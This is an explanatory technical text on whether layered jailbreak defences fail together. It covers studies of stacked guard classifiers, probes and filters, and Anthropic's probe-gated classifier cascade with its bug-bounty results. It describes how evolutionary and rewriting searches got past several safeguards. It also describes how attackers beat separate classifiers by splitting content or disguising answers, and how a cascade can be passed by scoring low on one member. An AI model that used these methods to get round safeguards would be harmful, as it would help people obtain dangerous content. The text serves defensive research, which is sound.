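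New human labels can correct errors that every member of the ensemble shares, if the labellers notice them. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if developers divided training into $k$ equal stages and fitted a new reward model to new labels before each stage. Under their formula for reinforcement learning, the final gold score would rise by $\beta d\ln k$, so four stages would add about $1.4\beta d$. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from stage to stage. Gao and colleagues did not test this assumption, and they expect the calculation to fail if the stages become too short.

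## Do layered jailbreak defences fail together?

To beat a safeguard stack, an attacker needs one prompt that passes every safeguard and still gets a harmful answer from the protected model, called the target.

### Fixed attacks

Stacking defences helps against attacks that weren't designed to beat the stack. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared 15 defences, alone and in combination. They picked five jailbreak methods that worked well on undefended models, then measured how much each defence reduced their success against two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The table covers three guard classifiers that check the prompt. In the combinations, any one guard could block the prompt.

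| Guard classifiers | Attack success left, as a share of the undefended rate | Share expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 46% | – |
| A guard with 20 billion parameters | 30% | – |
| WildGuard | 20% | – |
| PromptGuard and WildGuard | 13% | 9% |
| All three | 6% | 3% |

The last column is the product of the single guards' figures. Those figures are averages over five attacks, so the comparison is rough. The three guards together let through about twice as much as they would if they failed independently, but far less than any one of them alone.

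A larger combination of defences, which also modified the prompt and checked the answer, cut attack success by 97%. It worked about as well on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But it refused about 8% of 250 harmless requests, all of which those models had accepted without it.

None of these attacks adapted to the defences. Luo and Han acknowledge that choosing attacks by their success on undefended models may miss attacks aimed at a particular defence. They also chose the best defences for each stage separately before combining them, which could miss interactions between stages.

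### Seven safeguards under adaptive attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards against attackers who knew about them. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, a small 2023 model with weak safety training. They chose a weak model because they could only measure whether defences fail together if the defences sometimes failed. They repeated the study on Llama-2-7b-chat, also from 2023, which refuses much more readily. The results may not carry over to current models.

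Alotaibi and Ahmed's main attack was an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies and recombines prompts and keeps the most promising ones. They ran it separately against each safeguard for 100 harmful requests, and repeated everything three times with different random seeds. When the safeguard was a filter, the search could return only prompts that the filter let through. A separate language model then classified the target model's answers as harmful or not.

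| Safeguard | How it works | Attack success on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks prompts with stretches of improbable text | 72% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks prompts with an unusual mix of tokens, without using a model | 74% |
| Early-layer probe | Applies a linear formula to numbers from one of the target's early layers | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe | Does the same with a middle layer | 73% |
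| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds instructions that encourage the target to refuse | 75% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Gets answers to several slightly garbled copies of the prompt and takes a vote | 65% |
| Guard classifier | Uses a separate language model to judge the prompt and the answer | 3% |

Only the guard classifier greatly reduced attack success. The aggregator reduced it slightly, and the other five left it within the margin of error of the undefended rate.

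Some of those five defences work well against other attacks. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt from a static attack that adds the same odd-looking text to each request, but none from the evolutionary search. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain form, but none after the search altered them.

### Three ways to fail together

Two safeguards can "fail together" in different senses, and Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that researchers often confuse them.

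| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Request-level overlap | Attack each safeguard separately, then check whether the attacks succeeded on the same harmful requests |
| Same-prompt failure | Give both safeguards the same prompt and check whether both fail |
| Assembled-stack success | Attack the whole stack as one system |

Suppose one filter blocks unnatural text and another blocks text with a harmful meaning. An attacker beats each of them on the same 70 requests out of 100, so the request-level overlap is complete. But the prompts that beat the first filter are natural sentences with an obviously harmful meaning, and the prompts that beat the second are gibberish. Each filter blocks the prompts that beat the other, so no prompt beats both.

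Neither result shows what would happen if the attacker faced both filters at once. The attacker would need prompts that are both natural and harmless-looking, which neither separate attack required. Such prompts might exist for all 70 requests or for none. An ensemble member that rewrites the prompt also changes the input to later members.

### How much agreement comes from the attack?

To measure request-level overlap, Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded whether the attack on each safeguard succeeded for each request, then calculated $\varphi$ for every pair of safeguards. In the 15 pairs without the guard classifier, $\varphi$ was between 0.488 and 0.646. By themselves, these figures suggest that the safeguards share many weaknesses.

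A control experiment shows otherwise. The researchers ran the attack three times with no safeguard and compared the results in the same way. The three pairs of runs had $\varphi$ values of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, averaging 0.620. Two safeguards that never blocked anything would therefore have a $\varphi$ of about 0.620, because attacking them would be the same as running the attack twice more on the undefended target.

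Only five pairs of safeguards exceeded 0.620, and none by more than 0.026. That difference is much too small to measure here, because the three control values span 0.094 and the typical 95% interval for a pair in a single run was 0.343 wide. The study therefore can't show that any two safeguards share a weakness, but it can't rule out a moderate shared weakness either.

The six pairs that include the guard classifier had much lower values, between 0.014 and 0.110. These low values aren't good evidence of diversity, because $\varphi$ can't exceed about 0.11 when one member fails on 3% of requests and another on 72%, by the ceiling formula given earlier. The guard classifier and the likelihood filter had a $\varphi$ of 0.110, so nearly every request that got past the guard also got past the filter.

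The control values are well above zero because some requests are easier to jailbreak than others, an effect that Eckhardt and Lee described for software. The researchers estimated the size of this effect in two ways. In one, they adjusted each pair's $\varphi$ for how often the attack on the undefended target had succeeded on each request. For the 15 pairs without the guard, this lowered the average from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounts for 71% of the association.

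The other was to fit a model in which an attack on request $i$ through safeguard $d$ succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\alpha_d + u_i).$$

Here $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, $\alpha_d$ depends only on the safeguard, and $u_i$ depends only on the request and is normally distributed across requests. In this model, the safeguards' failures are correlated only because requests differ in difficulty. It predicts an average $\varphi$ of 0.487 for the same pairs, 83% of the observed value.

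Adjusting for difficulty removed a smaller share of the association on Llama-2, at 34%. The figures for that target are less reliable because the undefended attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests. The three control runs, compared in pairs, gave $\varphi$ values of 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. Relying on the first two runs would have been misleading, because they gave only the 0.504 value, which no pair of safeguards exceeded. The third run lowered the average to 0.304, which eight pairs of safeguards exceeded.

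Errors in judging the answers don't seem to explain the main result. The grading model's verdicts were very similar when it judged the same answers again, with an average $\varphi$ of 0.926. One of the researchers also labelled 618 of the answers, mostly difficult ones, without seeing the model's verdicts. With those labels, the control value on Vicuna fell to 0.594 and none of the 15 pairs exceeded it.

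### Many of the safeguards did nothing

To measure how often the safeguards failed on the same prompt, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from all eight searches (one for each safeguard and one for the undefended target). They ran each prompt through every safeguard, and through Vicuna with no safeguard.

Four members of the ensemble provided almost no defence against these 800 prompts. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe always failed together ($\varphi$ = 1.000) because neither blocked any prompt, and Vicuna's own answer was returned every time. The token-anomaly statistic let through 793 prompts, and the middle-layer probe let through 770.

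This affects nearly all the pairs. For 18 of the 21, the pair's $\varphi$ is within 0.04 of the smaller of its members' $\varphi$ with the undefended target. The pairs' values therefore mostly reflect how much each member changes, not how similar the two mechanisms are. The researchers recommend always including the undefended target in such comparisons. They ran this comparison only once, so they could not estimate how much the results would vary.

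A safeguard's block rate can also overstate how much protection it adds. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but almost all of those would have failed anyway, so its $\varphi$ with the undefended target was 0.965.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) identifies a similar problem in evaluations that credit a guard with every refusal, including those that come from the target itself. The guard produced only 41–45% of the refusals when it received the disguised attack, as it would in practice. It produced none when the harmful content came in a form it couldn't process, and 99% when the evaluators gave it the plain request behind the disguise. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't show that the guard is responsible for the refusals.

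### Attacking the assembled stack

A developer who has only tested safeguards separately might predict that an attack on the combined stack will succeed on the requests where every separate attack succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction with the results of direct attacks on six stacks around Vicuna.

| Stack | Attack success, measured | Predicted from separate attacks | Best member alone |
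|---|---|---|---|
| All seven members | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six members, without the guard classifier | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and perturbation aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |

In the five stacks without the guard classifier, the attack succeeded 7 to 10 percentage points more often than predicted. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between members. But the gap is still 7 points for the likelihood filter and the token-anomaly statistic, which can hardly interact because they let nearly everything through unchanged.

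Luck in the search explains this better. The attack succeeds on 74% of requests with no safeguard, and two such runs have a $\varphi$ of 0.620. The formula for joint failure then gives the share of requests on which both runs succeed:

$$0.74^2 + 0.620 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 = 0.667.$$

Predicting a stack's performance from these two runs would give an attack success rate of 67%, although neither run faced a defence. The true rate is 74%. With six runs, all of them would succeed on only about half of the requests, under the researchers' model of difficulty. Separate attacks therefore make a stack look stronger than it is, even if its members do nothing.

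None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six-member stack may have done better than its strongest member, the aggregator. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time against the stack (95% interval 51–62%) and 65% of the time against the aggregator alone (59–70%), but the intervals overlap. These rates are 17 and 9 points below the undefended rate, respectively. If the difference between the stack and the aggregator is real, it might come from diversity or from the way the members change one another's inputs.

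The guard classifier provided nearly all the protection in the seven-member stack. The attack beat the classifier alone 9 times in 300 attempts and the full stack 7 times, a difference that could easily be chance.

Llama-2 gave similar results. Without the guard classifier, attacks beat the stack on 6.3% of attempts, compared with a predicted 1.3%. They beat the best member alone on 5.3% of attempts.

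### A second kind of attack

The 3% figure for the guard classifier depends on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the separate attacks on Vicuna with a different search, in which a language model revises its own prompt based on the target's reply. This search tried a median of 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the evolutionary search.

| Safeguard | Evolutionary search | Rewriting by a language model | Either attack succeeds |
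|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 76% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 76% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 69% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% | 21% |

The smaller search did worse against every safeguard except the guard classifier, where it succeeded six times as often. The difference in search budget can't explain that exception. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the guard classifies the evolutionary search's prompts as jailbreak attempts but the rewritten requests as harmless.

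The rewriting attack succeeded almost as often with the guard (19%) as without it (22%). This comparison is biased against the guard, because the search against each safeguard continued from the prompts the undefended search had found and so had more chances to succeed.

The last column is a fairer summary, because a real attacker could try both methods. Against both, the guard lowers the attacker's success rate from 76% to 21%. It is still by far the strongest member, but it lets through about seven times as many attacks as it does against the evolutionary search alone. The priming prompt works well against the rewriting attack, but that doesn't help against an attacker who can switch to the evolutionary search.

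Adding the other members to the guard could still improve the defence against rewritten prompts. The priming prompt stopped most of those attacks, so it and the guard might do better together than either alone. The results for assembled stacks come from the evolutionary search, so they don't show whether this is true.

The second attack did confirm the result about pairs. Two runs of it against the undefended target had an average $\varphi$ of 0.296. Only one pair without the guard exceeded this, by 0.030.

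### The cost in refused requests

Each safeguard in a stack can also block harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how often this happened using 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones. They counted a refusal whether it came from a safeguard or from Vicuna.

| System | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|
| Vicuna alone | 8% |
| With the perturbation aggregator | 20% |
| With the guard classifier | 26% |
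| With the middle-layer probe | 26% |
| With the refusal-priming prompt | 39% |
| All seven, predicted from the members | 60% |
| All seven, measured | 83% |

The prediction of 60% counts every harmless request that at least one member refused when tested alone. The assembled stack refused all of those and 23 more. This gap was identical in all three repetitions, and it can't come from luck in a search, as the gap in attack success could, because nobody optimised the harmless prompts. The extra refusals probably come from interactions between the defences. The priming prompt makes Vicuna more likely to refuse, and the aggregator then votes over answers to garbled copies of the request, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

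An ensemble member that blocks different inputs from the others may catch more attacks, but it also adds more false refusals. Together, the seven members refused 60% of harmless requests. They would have refused 81% if their refusals had been independent, but they often refused the same requests. Some of this overlap comes from Vicuna itself, which refused 8% whichever safeguard was in use.

The full stack added too little protection against the evolutionary search to justify its extra refusals. Adding the other six members to the guard classifier prevented two more successful attacks in 300 attempts and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 26% to 83%. The stack also refused all but two of 400 harmless prompts from another collection, chosen because models tend to refuse them. On Llama-2, it let through none of 300 attacks but refused all 500 harmless requests. Llama-2 alone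 refused half of the 100 requests in the first collection and 88% of the 400 in the second.

*How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of defence. Some make a model refuse everything more often, and others help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Under the evolutionary search, the priming prompt behaved like the first kind, causing many more refusals of harmless requests without stopping more attacks.

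Thresholds also transfer badly between kinds of request. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle-layer probe's threshold to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, but it then blocked 26% of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. The early-layer probe distinguished two harmless collections of text better than it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, so it had mostly learned to recognise topics.

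### A probe and a classifier in production

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a different kind of ensemble. Its Constitutional Classifiers are guard classifiers trained on synthetic examples that language models generate from written rules about what is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that combines one of these classifiers with a probe to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

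Like the probes in the seven-member stack, this probe applies a linear formula to the protected model's activations, the numbers inside its layers. The model computes these anyway, so running the probe takes almost no extra computation. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word could not cause a refusal. The separate classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, judges the answer in the context of the whole exchange.

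The probe screens everything. If its score passes a fairly low threshold, the system also runs the classifier and combines the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The system refuses if $z$ is high enough. In a month of ordinary use, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system refused 0.05%.

In this design, a high score from one member does not guarantee a refusal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier runs only when the probe's score is above −2, and the system refuses when $z$ is above 0. An attack that scores −3 on the probe never reaches the classifier, even if the classifier would have given it a score of 10. An attack that scores 1 on the probe and −3 on the classifier has a $z$ of −0.8 and also gets through. An attacker may therefore succeed by getting a low enough score from just one member. In return,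 the system refuses fewer harmless requests than it would if either member could block a request by itself at the same threshold.

This defence depends on the probe detecting an attack, because the classifier runs only when the probe calls it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its output. However, the evolutionary search got past the middle-layer probe in the seven-member stack every time on Vicuna, which is a reason not to rely on this. That probe used only one layer of a small model, though, and the attacker could check every candidate prompt against it. Anthropic's probe uses all the layers, and its threshold for calling the classifier is much lower than a threshold for refusing would be.

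### How different are the probe and the classifier?

Cunningham and colleagues tested classifiers, alone and in combination, on about 7,000 exchanges from people's earlier attempts to break their systems. They set each to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations, then compared how many successful jailbreaks each one missed.

The probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier and better than a classifier about a third of Haiku's size. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked best, and substantially better than either alone. Combining the two separate classifiers helped much less, even though it takes more compute.

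The researchers attribute this to differences in how the members rank exchanges by score. The probe's ranking matched the Haiku classifier's less closely than the smaller classifier's ranking did. This fits Yang's finding about agent gates, where a different mechanism added more than another language model. Noise in the probe's scores could also produce a low rank correlation, but it would not explain why the combination missed fewer attacks.

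This is good evidence that diversity helped on a fixed set of attacks. The measured benefit may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the weights on the same exchanges they used for testing, although equal weights did almost as well. The attacks also came from people trying to break other systems, and nobody had optimised them against the probe and the classifier together.

### Human red-teaming

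Cunningham and colleagues also offered people bounties of up to $35,000 to attack four successive systems. The participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on all eight target questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" was a method that got answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by red-teamers | Ordinary traffic refused |
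|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The rate of vulnerabilities fell most, from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand queries, when a single classifier that sees both the prompt and the answer replaced two separate classifiers. This improvement came from giving one classifier more information rather than from adding a different one to the ensemble. Attackers had beaten the separate classifiers by spreading harmful content across harmless-looking pieces, or by getting the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. A classifier that sees both is better placed to notice these attacks.

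The probe brought the rate down further, from 0.009 to 0.005, but the counts are too small to show that the system became safer. If the last two systems were equally easy to break, the final one would still account for at most one of their six vulnerabilities about half the time. Even the larger drop could be luck, since by the same calculation at most 2 of the first 15 vulnerabilities would be found in the second system about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed some of the questions and bounties during testing.

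The saving in cost is much clearer. Using a probe made the final system about eight times cheaper than the previous one, and the final system refused only slightly more traffic. Its refusal rate can't be compared with the 83% for the seven-member stack, because most ordinary requests are unrelated to the subjects these classifiers cover. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so chemists and biologists may get more refusals than the average user.

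Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. However, the bounty programme had also found none for the previous system, which had two classifiers and no probe. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.
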